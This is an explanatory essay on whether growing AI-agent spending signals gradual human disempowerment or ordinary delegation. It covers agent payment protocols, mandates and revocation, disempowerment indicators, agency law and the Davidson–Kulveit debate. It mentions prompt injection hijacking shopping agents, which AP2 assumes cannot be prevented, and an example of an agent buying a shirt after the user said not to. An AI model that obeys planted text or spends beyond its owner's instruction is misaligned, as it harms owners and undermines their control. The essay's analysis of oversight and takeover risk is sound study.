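# Rising AI spending and capital: a sign of lost human control or ordinary delegation?

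## How AI agents come to spend and manage money

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks and can act on the world. Some agents now buy goods for shoppers or data and computing for businesses, and a few trade financial assets. Each agent has an owner, the person or organisation whose money it uses, and a provider, the company that supplies the model or the agent service and can change how the agent behaves.

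Online payment systems were designed for a person to look at a web page and click "buy", which may not happen when an agent makes the purchase. Google's engineers designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for agent purchases, around three questions listed in the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*: how anyone can verify that the owner gave the agent authority for a particular purchase, how a shop can know that the request matches what the owner wanted, and who is responsible for a mistake. Companies have responded with arrangements that differ mainly in when, if ever, a human has to agree.

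### One purchase, three ways to pay

Suppose an owner wants a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers and will pay up to $200.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, requires the owner to approve every purchase an AI agent makes. The owner adds a card once and tells the agent (OpenAI calls these agents "dots") what to buy. After the agent finds the items and fills the basket, the owner reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*. Each approval leaves a record of what the owner allowed. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The agent pays with the token, and the charge goes to the real card, as Pogorelec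 (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. Neither the agent nor the shop receives the real number, and the owner can still dispute a defective item with the card company.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promotes the security check on every purchase, but the check may be temporary. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, approves of this, and writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that an agent that needs approval each time is "a faster checkout button, not an agent". The Wallet's reach is also very small so far, because it is open only to adult US subscribers on the ChatGPT Pro plan. For both reasons, it is weak evidence about how much approval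 owners will insist on in the long run.

**A signed mandate with limits.** AP2 lets the owner agree to a set of limits beforehand and then leave. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, which confirmed the gift in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. AP2 also has a mode in which the owner approves the final basket, much as in ChatGPT Wallet. With the owner absent, the purchase runs like this:

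1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. A checkout mandate lists what it may buy and where, and a payment mandate lists how much it may pay and to whom. In the protocol's own sample files the checkout mandate covers one model of gold sneaker from one shop, the payment mandate caps the price at $200, and both expire after an hour.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen, shows these limits to the owner, checks a fingerprint or face, and signs the mandates. This screen must run on ordinary deterministic code, with no language model involved. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so that another agent cannot use them.
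3. The owner leaves. The agent assembles a basket and the shop sends back a signed checkout for sneakers at $199.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact basket with its own key. A cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the checkout) ties them to it.
5. The credential provider, which holds the owner's payment details, checks the closed payment mandate against the owner's limits and releases a payment token. The shop checks the basket against the checkout mandate and starts the charge. The shop's payment processor verifies the payment mandate again, and signed receipts go back to the agent.

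Owners can also set a total budget, a range of dates, or a recurring permission such as twelve monthly payments. AP2 includes all these checks because its designers assume nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page or in a message hijacks an agent. They therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on these restrictions to limit the damage. A hijacked agent could still buy bad sneakers for $199, but it should not be able to buy a $900 watch.

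The signing key in step 2 does not have to be the owner's. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also allows verifiers to accept signatures from agent providers on a trusted list. In that case, the shop relies on the provider's assurance that the owner agreed.

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets an agent pay per request from a wallet. It is named after 402 "Payment Required", a response code that had been in web standards since the 1990s but was little used. The protocol suits small purchases of data and computing. In the sneaker task, the agent would use it before buying the shoes, to pay a stock-lookup service a cent per query to find which shops have the right size.

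The agent sends an ordinary web request. The server returns the 402 code with a price, the accepted currency and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs a payment and sends the request again. The server verifies the payment and returns the data. It often verifies through a "facilitator", a service that checks the signature and the balance and submits the transfer to a blockchain. The whole exchange takes seconds, and the agent doesn't need an account with the seller. *Pay for services with x402*, a developer guide from Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, says of the payment step, "No human approval needed." Most of the money moves as USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. The owner has to put USDC in the wallet beforehand but doesn't have to do anything after that.

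### Mandate, override and revocation

A mandate records what an agent may do with its owner's money, including the limits, purpose and duration. In ChatGPT Wallet, each approval amounts to a mandate for one basket. In AP2, the mandate is a signed file that outsiders can check. A basic x402 payment has no mandate. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the signature in the standard scheme commits the payer to a recipient, an amount, a one-time number and an expiry time, but does not even specify the item for sale. The owner may well have given the agent careful instructions, but they stay with the agent, so the seller cannot check them.

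A wallet balance usefully caps the loss, but Wagman argues that a mandate must also set the purpose of the spending, including conditions such as asking before the agent buys anything nonrefundable. Most current mandates specify little of this, since they deal with prices, timing and product details.

An override stops or changes one action while the agent's authority continues. The ChatGPT Wallet owner who dislikes the sneakers can decline the basket, and the agent can come back with another pair. In AP2's unattended mode the owner is not there to object, but the shop or the credential provider can reject the agent's mandate as unresolved and bring the owner back to approve in person. With x402 an override would have to arrive in the moments before the wallet signs, so in practice it would need to come from other software. Once the payment settles, the owner can no longer override it and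 has to seek a refund.

Revocation ends the agent's authority altogether. How much work that takes depends on how long the authority would otherwise last. ChatGPT Wallet's approvals end with each purchase, so an owner can stop giving them. An AP2 mandate can outlast the owner's change of mind, so AP2's specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the job. A one-hour mandate to buy sneakers is harmless, but a mandate for twelve monthly payments has to last most of a year. For x402, Fireblocks, a company that provides digital-asset infrastructure, describes each signature as covering one transfer of a specific amount, with no long-lived approval behind it. The owner therefore has no standing permission to cancel, and has to take away the money or the signing key to stop the agent.

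An agent can also accidentally keep its authority to spend after a user tells it not to buy something. In Aashis Luitel's example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop accepts the order because the agent presents a valid access token, based on a permission the user may have granted weeks before. The instruction not to buy never left the provider's system. A US Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would define one class of user agents as acting under limited, revocable authority, but revoking that authority protects the user only if the revocation reaches whichever computer checks the permission.

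*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes revoking an agent's mandate from switching the agent off, and notes that different parties can hold the two powers. A customer may have the power to end the agent's authority, while the vendor that runs it has the power to shut it down.

### Spending and capital, ownership and control

Agent-directed spending is spending in which an AI agent chooses the timing, the payee or the amount, such as when it buys sneakers. Agent-managed capital consists of assets that an agent buys, sells or reinvests without approval of each step, with the proceeds returning to the agent. An agent given $1,000 for groceries has no authority left once the money is spent, whereas an agent given $1,000 to keep invested may make thousands of trades over several years under a single instruction, with its gains and errors compounding.

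Controls that suit the grocery agent work poorly for the investing agent. AP2's budget limit, for example, adds up every payment under a mandate and blocks any that would push the sum over the limit. An investing agent that invested the same $1,000 ten times would make $10,000 of purchases, although little more than $1,000 was ever at risk. Counting repeated trades this way can also inflate any statistic that combines trades with grocery purchases.

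Formal ownership is the legal right to money or assets, whoever decides how they are used. Effective control is the practical ability to notice what an agent does, stop it and redirect the money without serious harm. The two normally go together, but an owner can have one without the other even when nobody has broken a rule. For example, a hardware wholesaler might let an agent choose suppliers, negotiate terms and pay invoices. The agent does this well, so the wholesaler doesn't replace purchasing staff who leave. Three years later, the bank account is still in the firm's name, and the wholesaler can revoke the agent's access in a minute. But the agent deals with 400 suppliers on terms that no employee knows, and the warehouse would run out of stock after two weeks without it. The wholesaler still has formal ownership but, except in an emergency, has lost effective control.

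(A firm that leaned on one brilliant human purchasing manager could end up in much the same position. That is a reason to be careful about treating the wholesaler's trouble as something new.)

### What rising spending can and cannot tell

The volume of spending by AI agents is not enough to show what its growth means, because people on all sides of the dispute expect it to rise. Some fear disempowerment, a lasting loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and expect agents to handle more and more money along the way. Others see ordinary delegation that owners can end when they like, and expect spending to grow because people use tools that save them time. Still others see control becoming concentrated, with fewer humans in command as decisions move from many owners to the few companies that provide the agents. They expect spending to rise because more of it would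 pass through those companies' services.

The likelihood ratio makes this precise. It is the probability of an observation if one view is true, divided by its probability if a rival view is true. Multiplying the odds one held before the observation by this ratio gives the odds one should hold after it:

odds after = odds before × (probability if view A is true ÷ probability if view B is true)

Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4, a 20% chance, that people are losing control rather than merely delegating. Agent spending then doubles within a year. If a doubling had a 90% chance under either view, the odds are multiplied by 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1 and stay at 1 to 4. A survey then finds that most firms that tried to take purchasing back from their agents gave up within a month. If this finding had a 60% chance under loss of control and a 10% chance under delegation, the odds are multiplied by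 6 and become 6 to 4, which raises the probability from 20% to 60%.

These numbers are made up, and estimates for real observations would be rough. The ratio for spending need not be exactly 1. At 0.95 against 0.9 it would be about 1.06, which would barely change anyone's view. A fall, such as the contraction in monthly x402 transactions after late 2025 that Ling and colleagues report, would also make little difference. A ratio compares only two views at a time. Firms that cannot do without their agents might be just as likely if control had moved to providers, in which case the survey would not help distinguish that view from the one it supports. Five articles about one survey are still one observation, so the factor of 6 should be applied only once.

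To be useful as an early sign, or leading indicator, of lost control, a measurement must change before control is lost, while people can still act. It must also seldom give false alarms, which is hard when the event is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 industries are heading for a lasting loss of control, and an indicator goes off in 90% of those 10 and in 10% of the rest. Its likelihood ratio of 9 is respectable, but it would still produce 99 false alarms along with 9 true ones.

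Rising spending by AI agents would probably come before any loss of human control over money, since agents have to handle money before people can lose control of it through them. But as a warning sign, it would give false alarms in every industry where agents are simply useful. Failed attempts to take authority back from agents distinguish lost control from ordinary delegation far better, but by the time they are common, it may be too late for a warning.

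## The case that rising AI spending is an early sign of lost human control

The best-known argument that people could lose control of the economy without anyone seizing it comes from *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could be left with little influence over the economy, the state and culture, and no way of getting it back, simply because AI systems gradually improve and take over more of the work people do now. This could happen even if the systems mostly do what their operators ask and none of them seeks power. Near its end, the paper suggests measuring several things, including spending by AI agents.

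### Why economies serve people at all

An economy produces roughly what people want for two reasons. People choose what to buy, so a firm that makes things nobody wants goes out of business. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US GDP. Production also needs people's work, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. (The percentages add up to more than 100 because one counts what people spend and the other what they earn.)

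Consumer choice is an explicit form of control, like voting. The need for labour also gives people control, though less visibly, and nobody designed it as a safeguard. A firm that needs skilled staff has to offer them something, and a government that relies on taxes on wages has a reason to keep its population healthy and educated. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed".

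The argument requires only that economies would serve people worse if economies no longer needed people, so it can hold even if they serve people fairly badly now. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction to the argument, concedes wars and harmful pollution, but replies that people have on the whole become richer, more numerous and longer-lived. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the stronger doubt that a society whose grasp of the facts has already weakened may be unable to recognise the problem and organise against it. That would make the danger greater, but also make AI less responsible for it.

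### How AI could weaken both ties

Competition is the main reason firms hand spending decisions to AI. A wholesaler whose AI agent reorders stock at 3 a.m. has lower costs than a rival whose purchasing manager checks the figures at 9 a.m. The rival can copy the arrangement, charge more or accept a lower profit. Neither firm wants less control over its purchasing, but Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that resist this competitive pressure to lose out eventually to firms that don't.

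The pressure is stronger because AI systems are cheap to copy. A good purchasing manager needs two decades of upbringing and schooling, then years of practice, and can work for only one firm at a time. A company that has trained an AI system to do the job can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing.

Gaps in regulation also encourage employers to replace people with software. An employer who does so no longer has to pay payroll tax or follow labour law for that job, and legislators may take years to write rules for systems that change every few months.

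People also stop investing in human skills. If students and employers expect AI to do purchasing better within five years, fewer of them will pay for training in it. There will then be fewer good purchasing managers, which makes AI look even better by comparison. This can begin before AI outperforms anyone, if many people believe it soon will.

Consumer choice can weaken in two ways. Most people get their money from work, so if wages shrink, they buy less and firms rely more on other firms as customers. Or people keep their money but let agents choose what to buy, as OpenAI expects users of its ChatGPT Wallet to do eventually. Agent-directed spending could rise in either case, but someone with no income can't buy bread, while someone whose agent buys it can still complain and switch agents.

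Kulveit and colleagues think the same pressures would reach the governments that might otherwise step in. Firms that profit from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and a state that gets its tax revenue from AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens. The researchers also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

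The national security paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a related "erosion of control" that starts with AI systems writing emails and handling administrative tasks. The systems go on to supervise departments and run supply chains too complex for any person to manage. Once AI sets the pace of business, firms need still more AI to keep up. Eventually nobody can remove it from essential markets and infrastructure without risking collapse, much as nobody can shut off a power grid without immense disruption. Armed forces face the same problem, because one that gave up its automated defences would be outmatched.

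Hendrycks and colleagues stress that each decision along the way looks sensible because it saves time or money. Their account clearly explains how people could lose control while the off switch still works, because using it would become too expensive. The hardware wholesaler that can no longer do without its purchasing agent is in this position. But they present this as a forecast and don't estimate how expensive switching off AI has become in any industry.

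### Richer and less influential

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means people's share of influence over the economy shrinks, although they may be getting richer. Absolute disempowerment means people become less able to get what they need.

A fall in consumers' share of the economy could turn into an absolute loss, even if people get richer at first. In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units a year, consumers buy 70. Over a few decades, AI-run firms expand output to 1,000 units, and consumers buy 210. People can now buy three times as much, but their purchases steer 21% of production instead of 70%. Later, output reaches 2,000 units, and the firms' demand for land and electricity raises prices until people can afford only 60 units, fewer than the 70 they bought at the start.

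In this example, GDP rises throughout, and grows strongly even during the years of relative disempowerment, because it includes investment. A new data centre adds to GDP whether or not anything it produces reaches a household. Strong growth therefore would not show that people were keeping their influence.

Duvenaud told Wiblin that goods and services would probably get much cheaper at first, and that people might live comfortably for a long time while the machine economy grew. He expects the frightening phase to come later, once that economy had doubled enough times to make some basic resource, perhaps land or power, scarce again. People would then have to compete for it with machines that make more profitable use of it.

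Wiblin objected that if people own the AI systems, the profits flow to people, who should end up richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings, too, once owned everything and became figureheads. In his view, a small group who own a vast machine economy, but neither produce anything nor understand it, could not count on others to respect their property. In December 2025, he discussed the erosion of property rights again on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*.

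The examples show that formal ownership can outlast effective control, but they are weaker evidence about where control goes. Aristocrats and kings lost out to other people, such as industrialists and members of parliament, who fought for their own interests. Software that follows its owner's instructions is a different kind of successor. A commenter on the post announcing *Gradual Disempowerment* thought that power was more likely to concentrate among some humans, or in straightforwardly misaligned AI systems, than to slip away from everyone. Duvenaud himself told Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting a small rent forever.

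(Duvenaud also puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. That is not an estimate for gradual disempowerment alone. The future he thinks likeliest goes some way down this road before AI alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens.)

### The indicators

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose four indicators:

- labour's share of GDP
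- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make
- the scale of unsupervised AI spending
- how wealth is distributed between industries that rely heavily on AI and those that rely on people

Statistical offices already publish the first indicator, while the others would need new data. Consumer spending's share of GDP, now 70%, would be a poor substitute because it would barely change as people delegated more to AI. If AI agents chose every American family's groceries, the purchases would still count as consumer spending. The spending indicator is meant to detect this shift, which the national accounts would miss.

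Anyone using it has to decide what "unsupervised" means. ChatGPT Wallet purchases would not count. An AP2 purchase within limits that the owner signed beforehand is harder to classify, as is an x402 payment that follows instructions only the agent has seen. The total for a given year could be tiny or large, depending on how these cases are classified.

*The Agentic Economy* (2026) attempts a broader measurement and finds that no single indicator is enough. It combines AI investment, adoption by firms, robot installations, data centres' electricity use and labour-market projections. These show how much AI there is and what it runs on, but not whether a person or an agent made a given decision or whether anyone could have reversed it.

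### From more agent spending to less human control

Kulveit and colleagues list unsupervised spending beside other measures and do not rest their case on it. Anyone who reads its growth as a sign of lost control goes further than they do, and needs at least these premises:

1. Agents made real choices about the extra spending, rather than just carrying out purchases that people had already decided on.
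2. Those choices replaced human ones. When an agent pays a cent for a stock lookup that no person would have bothered with, it displaces nobody.
3. The agents' choices depart, or will come to depart, from what people want.
4. Owners cannot notice this and correct it at a cost they can bear.
5. The control that owners lose does not simply pass to other people.
6. The loss lasts.

If each of the six premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%, which is far from certain though still alarming. But payment data bear mainly on the first premise and a little on the second. Support for the other four comes from the theory, which holds, for instance, that competition makes correction too expensive and that falling investment in skills makes the loss last.

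It's not obvious that the argument needs the third premise. The wholesaler lost effective control even though its agent did the job well. If control is an ability, people can lose it while everything goes well. Showing that they should mind takes a further argument, such as that things may stop going well.

### Trying to measure human influence directly

Some researchers have tried to measure what people can bring about, instead of counting what AI does. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several formal measures of this ability. One of them, called POWER, is the average of how well a person could do across a range of possible goals if they acted as well as possible. The paper criticizes POWER for confusing control with luck, because a person who receives great rewards whatever they do scores high despite controlling nothing. This fairly describes someone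 living on dividends from a machine economy in which they have no say, so POWER could miss relative disempowerment entirely.

Another measure, empowerment, is how much a person's choice of action affects what happens next, expressed in bits. If four buttons reliably lead to four different outcomes, the person has two bits of empowerment, and if all four lead to the same outcome, the person has none. This measure avoids the problem of luck but doesn't account for what the person wants or understands. The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons, so the person can change a great deal but doesn't know how to get any particular result.

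*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) tries to fix this by defining power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, allowing for people's beliefs, social norms and limited rationality. This definition comes closer to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about, but it leaves out people's power to influence what others can attain, which is much of what money and votes are for.

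The largest set of real data comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million chat conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, took part in the study. The paper counts people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. Actions that someone else takes on their behalf also count, so the definition could cover a shopping agent.

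The researchers could seldom see what users did afterwards, so they mostly rated the potential for such harm. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations with user feedback, although a change in who gives feedback could explain that.

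Sharma and colleagues hold that deferring to an AI or losing a skill to it is not disempowering in itself. By their definition, someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost nothing that matters. On this view, an owner whose agent reliably buys the right things remains in charge, however much it spends. But Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowering potential. If the same holds for purchases, an owner's satisfaction with an agent would be poor evidence that the owner is still in control.

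The study offers little evidence about the economy as a whole. A person could keep accurate beliefs and authentic values through every conversation with AI and still live in an economy that no longer responds to them. Sharma and colleagues describe the gradual disempowerment scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything they measured. They suggest that what they measured could lead to that scenario if teams of people and AI systems outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less faithfully.

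### Having little influence and having no way back

The disempowerment that worries Kulveit and colleagues is lasting, and much delegation could happen without it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it. They write that "delegation alone does not establish this endpoint", because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The transfer of authority, the erosion of influence and the loss of ways to restore it each need separate evidence.

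The wholesaler has little influence over its own purchasing, but it could regain control. It could hire an experienced buyer from a competitor, run the two systems side by side for six months and learn who its 400 suppliers are. That would be expensive and embarrassing, but possible. Now suppose that every wholesaler made the same choice ten years ago. The experienced buyers have retired, colleges no longer teach purchasing, and the suppliers have built their own ordering systems for agents and closed their sales offices. A firm that wanted its purchasing back could not find an experienced buyer to hire or reach a salesperson at its suppliers.

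Agent spending could be the same in both cases. They differ in whether the skills and institutions needed for a reversal still exist, so the decline in human skills may deserve more attention as a warning than the growth in payments. The decline should also be easier to date, since a training course closes in a particular year.

People could have little influence for a long time before the loss became permanent. 80,000 Hours describes how the first firms to adopt AI succeed, so competitors copy them. Later, a board might try to change direction against its AI's advice, then give up when the share price plummets. Agent spending would have been climbing all along, so its growth would not show when the last good chance to turn back had passed.

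### How much is not how well

A basic objection to this inference is that spending measures how much owners delegate to AI agents, which doesn't determine how much control they have over them. An owner who lets an agent make a thousand small purchases a month, reads the statement and changes the limits when something looks wrong may have more control than one who approves every purchase without looking. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered, and many would simply be pleased with all the useful work.

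The post concludes that adoption figures need to be supplemented with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use the AI. It also suggests testing whether human overseers flag planted examples of problems. A commenter adds that such tests would catch the expected failures but miss institutional ones, as when an overseer spots the problem but the organisation is slow to act or worries about liability. Adding such evidence would improve the measurement, but it would also mean conceding the objection, because the evidence would then come mainly from the tests of oversight and the spending total would add very little.

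Kulveit and colleagues have a better reply, which is that the volume of AI spending matters in itself. On their account, institutions have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part, so how well they serve people depends on how much is left for people to do. Owners may find their agents obedient, and surveys may show that oversight is working, while institutions come to need people less. By the time control visibly weakened, people would have lost the leverage they needed to restore it. This is a serious reason to watch the volume of spending even when every agent behaves well.

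However, this reply supports alarm about a falling labour share much more than alarm about rising agent purchases. A firm needs one person fewer when an agent takes over a job, but a supermarket needs a family's money just as much after an agent takes over the shopping, and still loses it if the family is unhappy and switches. The reply is a strong argument about spending only where agents spend money that their firms earned from other firms' agents, and where little of that trade depends on what any person wants to buy.

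## The case that it is ordinary delegation

People delegated spending long before AI existed. Eighteenth-century merchants sent ships' captains abroad to sell one cargo and choose another to buy. Investors authorize brokers to trade without calling them first, and advertisers give software a budget and a maximum bid, then let it enter thousands of auctions a day. On the ordinary-delegation view, an AI agent with a payment card continues this practice, and people remain in control because they can withdraw the agent's authority whenever they like.

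### Whom a purchase binds

Lawyers call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. (This sense of "agent" is centuries older than the software sense.) Agency law determines when the agent's deals bind the principal. US courts often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which distinguishes actual from apparent authority.

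Actual authority depends on what the principal has told the agent, in words or by conduct. If a hardware wholesaler tells its purchasing manager to order up to $5,000 of hinges at a time, the manager has actual authority to place a $4,000 order, and the wholesaler must pay for it.

Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. Suppose a wholesaler's manager has placed $8,000 orders with one supplier for years, and the wholesaler then cuts the manager's limit to $5,000 without telling the supplier. The next $8,000 order exceeds the manager's actual authority, but the supplier had good reason to believe it was authorized. The wholesaler therefore still has to pay, and can then try to recover its loss from the manager.

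A principal can withdraw actual authority at almost any time, even if that breaches a contract with the agent and the principal has to pay damages. The main exception is a power given as security, such as a lender's power to sell collateral. Apparent authority can last until outsiders have reason to know that the actual authority has ended, so a careful wholesaler that withdraws its manager's authority tells its suppliers as well as the manager.

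The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so an AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if nobody reviewed the deal. *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (PYMNTS, 2026), which draws on an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, explains that the software cannot be liable because it has no legal personhood in the US. It cannot own property or take on obligations, and a court cannot order it to pay damages. Responsibility has to fall on a user, a developer, a platform operator or some other legally recognised party.

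Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot, rather than the airline, was responsible for the chatbot's wrong advice about fares. The tribunal rejected this defence in 2024. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that people who build payment agents still cite the ruling.

It is less clear which person should pay. The agent that bought a shirt after its user had told it not to was using a permission the user had granted weeks before. By analogy with apparent authority, the shop can argue that it reasonably relied on the user's permission. The user can reply that a shop dealing with software should ask for a more recent one. Card-network rules may settle this before any court does. Cross reports that merchants currently bear the cost of disputed agent purchases by default, under rules written for human buyers.

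This body of law gives considerable support to the benign view, because however much AI agents spend, the money belongs to a person or organisation that has the right to end the arrangement. But the law also protects principals by holding human agents responsible for what they do. A manager who exceeds a limit can be fired, sued and discredited. An AI agent has no job or reputation to lose and cannot be sued, so its owner must rely on a claim against the provider, if the contract allows one.

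### What it costs to delegate

In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling studied what owners lose when managers don't run a company quite as the owners would. They divided these "agency costs" into the owners' spending on monitoring, the managers' spending on reassuring the owners (which they called bonding), and a residual loss from managers' decisions that still aren't the best ones for the owners.

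Suppose a firm saves $50,000 a year by delegating its purchasing to an AI agent. It spends $8,000 on checking a sample of orders. The provider pays for an outside audit, which adds $2,000 to the firm's bill, and the agent's poor choices cost another $10,000. These agency costs total $20,000, so the firm gains $30,000. If it checked every order, poor choices might cost only $2,000, but the checking would cost $30,000. With the audit still adding $2,000, the firm would gain only $16,000.

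A sensible owner therefore puts up with some bad purchases and leaves many others unchecked. On this account, both are expected when delegation works well and are not signs of lost control. Owners may also delegate more because monitoring gets cheaper. An AI agent can log every offer it considered, which few purchasing managers would do. If better logs halved the cost of checking, spending by AI agents would probably rise while owners knew more about where their money went.

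The theory fits AI agents imperfectly, because Jensen and Meckling's managers care about their pay. Shareholders can motivate a manager with stock options, but an owner cannot make an AI agent careful by offering it a bonus. The owner can only choose a different provider or set tighter limits. The owner also needs some idea of the residual loss to do the calculation. A wholesaler whose staff no longer understand purchasing may estimate that loss at $10,000 when it is $60,000, and keep delegating even though it loses money by doing so.

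Speed can also make the right to withdraw authority less useful. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the US brokerage Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The firm had the right to stop the software at any time, and eventually did, but it needed a rescue by outside investors within days. Still, the loss fell on the firm that had chosen to use the software, and people remained in charge of the stock market.

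### If people own the machines

Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will lose economic influence once firms no longer need their labour. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, accepts that wages may disappear but doubts that economic power would pass to AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he calls very rough notes, he asks where the income would go instead.

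Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. AI then takes over every job, output grows to 1,000 units, and wages fall to zero. If AI systems earn nothing, all 1,000 units go to the people who own the data centres, factories and land. People as a whole still receive all the income, as they did before. Davidson expects it to be concentrated among far fewer people, but that is different from all people losing power.

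Davidson argues that even if AI systems earned wages, they would have little left to save. Anyone can quickly run more copies of an AI system, so competition between copies would push their wages down to roughly the cost of the computing they run on. If they did earn more, governments could tax away over half of it and give it to people. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected in the comments that the same reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, because competition pushes their revenue towards their costs. In reality, some companies earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain lasting advantages. Davidson conceded that wages would probably stay somewhat above the cost of computing. The objection is a good one, but it matters little while AI systems cannot legally own savings.

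Davidson also distinguishes competitive pressure to hand over decisions from competitive pressure to hand over ownership. An investor who approves every trade may well lose to one who lets AI trade freely. But the second investor can let AI make as much money as possible without oversight and still own all the money. Giving the AI a share of the profits would leave less to reinvest. He seems right about this, and competition may even discourage owners from sharing their capital with AI.

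It is harder to say whether people could keep collecting the income. Kulveit replied that property rights and taxes both depend on the state, so people would rely on it much more. Davidson asked why, since property already depends on the state. A co-author answered that wages give people something to fall back on. A worker can still earn a living after losing her savings, but a pensioner without his pension may go hungry.

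Davidson suggests that a government could give everyone some money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income without the government having to redistribute money again every year. They would still need courts and police to protect their investments, so the scheme would address only part of Kulveit's worry.

The historical evidence for that worry is also weaker than it looks. Duvenaud's examples were aristocrats who missed out on industrial wealth and kings who became figureheads. A commenter on Davidson's notes pointed out that English kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II was deposed, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. A reader of another online essay, *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, asked for statistics on what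 typically happened to aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution. Those statistics would help, because a few examples of ruined aristocrats don't show how most landowners fared.

### Gaining control by giving up decisions

Kulveit and colleagues generally treat the transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. Davidson thinks it could be a gain, and that refusing it could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. More capable AI systems that shared people's goals could handle complicated problems better, and so increase people's effective control.

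Delegation like this already happens on a small scale. A pensioner who finds electricity tariffs confusing may stay on an expensive one for ten years. If an agent compares 40 tariffs every month, switches her when it saves money and explains the change in two sentences, she makes fewer decisions but gets more of what she wants and understands her bill better.

Kulveit replied by asking whom the AI would be aligned with. If a government's AI systems served the state as an institution, officials might rubber-stamp decisions that nobody had really made. If the systems served one leader, a republic could become a personal dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee this and change the systems' goals.

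Part of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and approves, and is not egregiously bad at handling conflicts between those wishes. Davidson accepted this definition but still disagreed, responding that with such AI he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

Davidson also argues that a gradual loss of influence leaves time to respond, whereas people may notice a sudden AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup too late. A gradual loss would be easier to study as it happened, and people would have powerful AI to help them deal with it, so he concludes that most of the work can wait.

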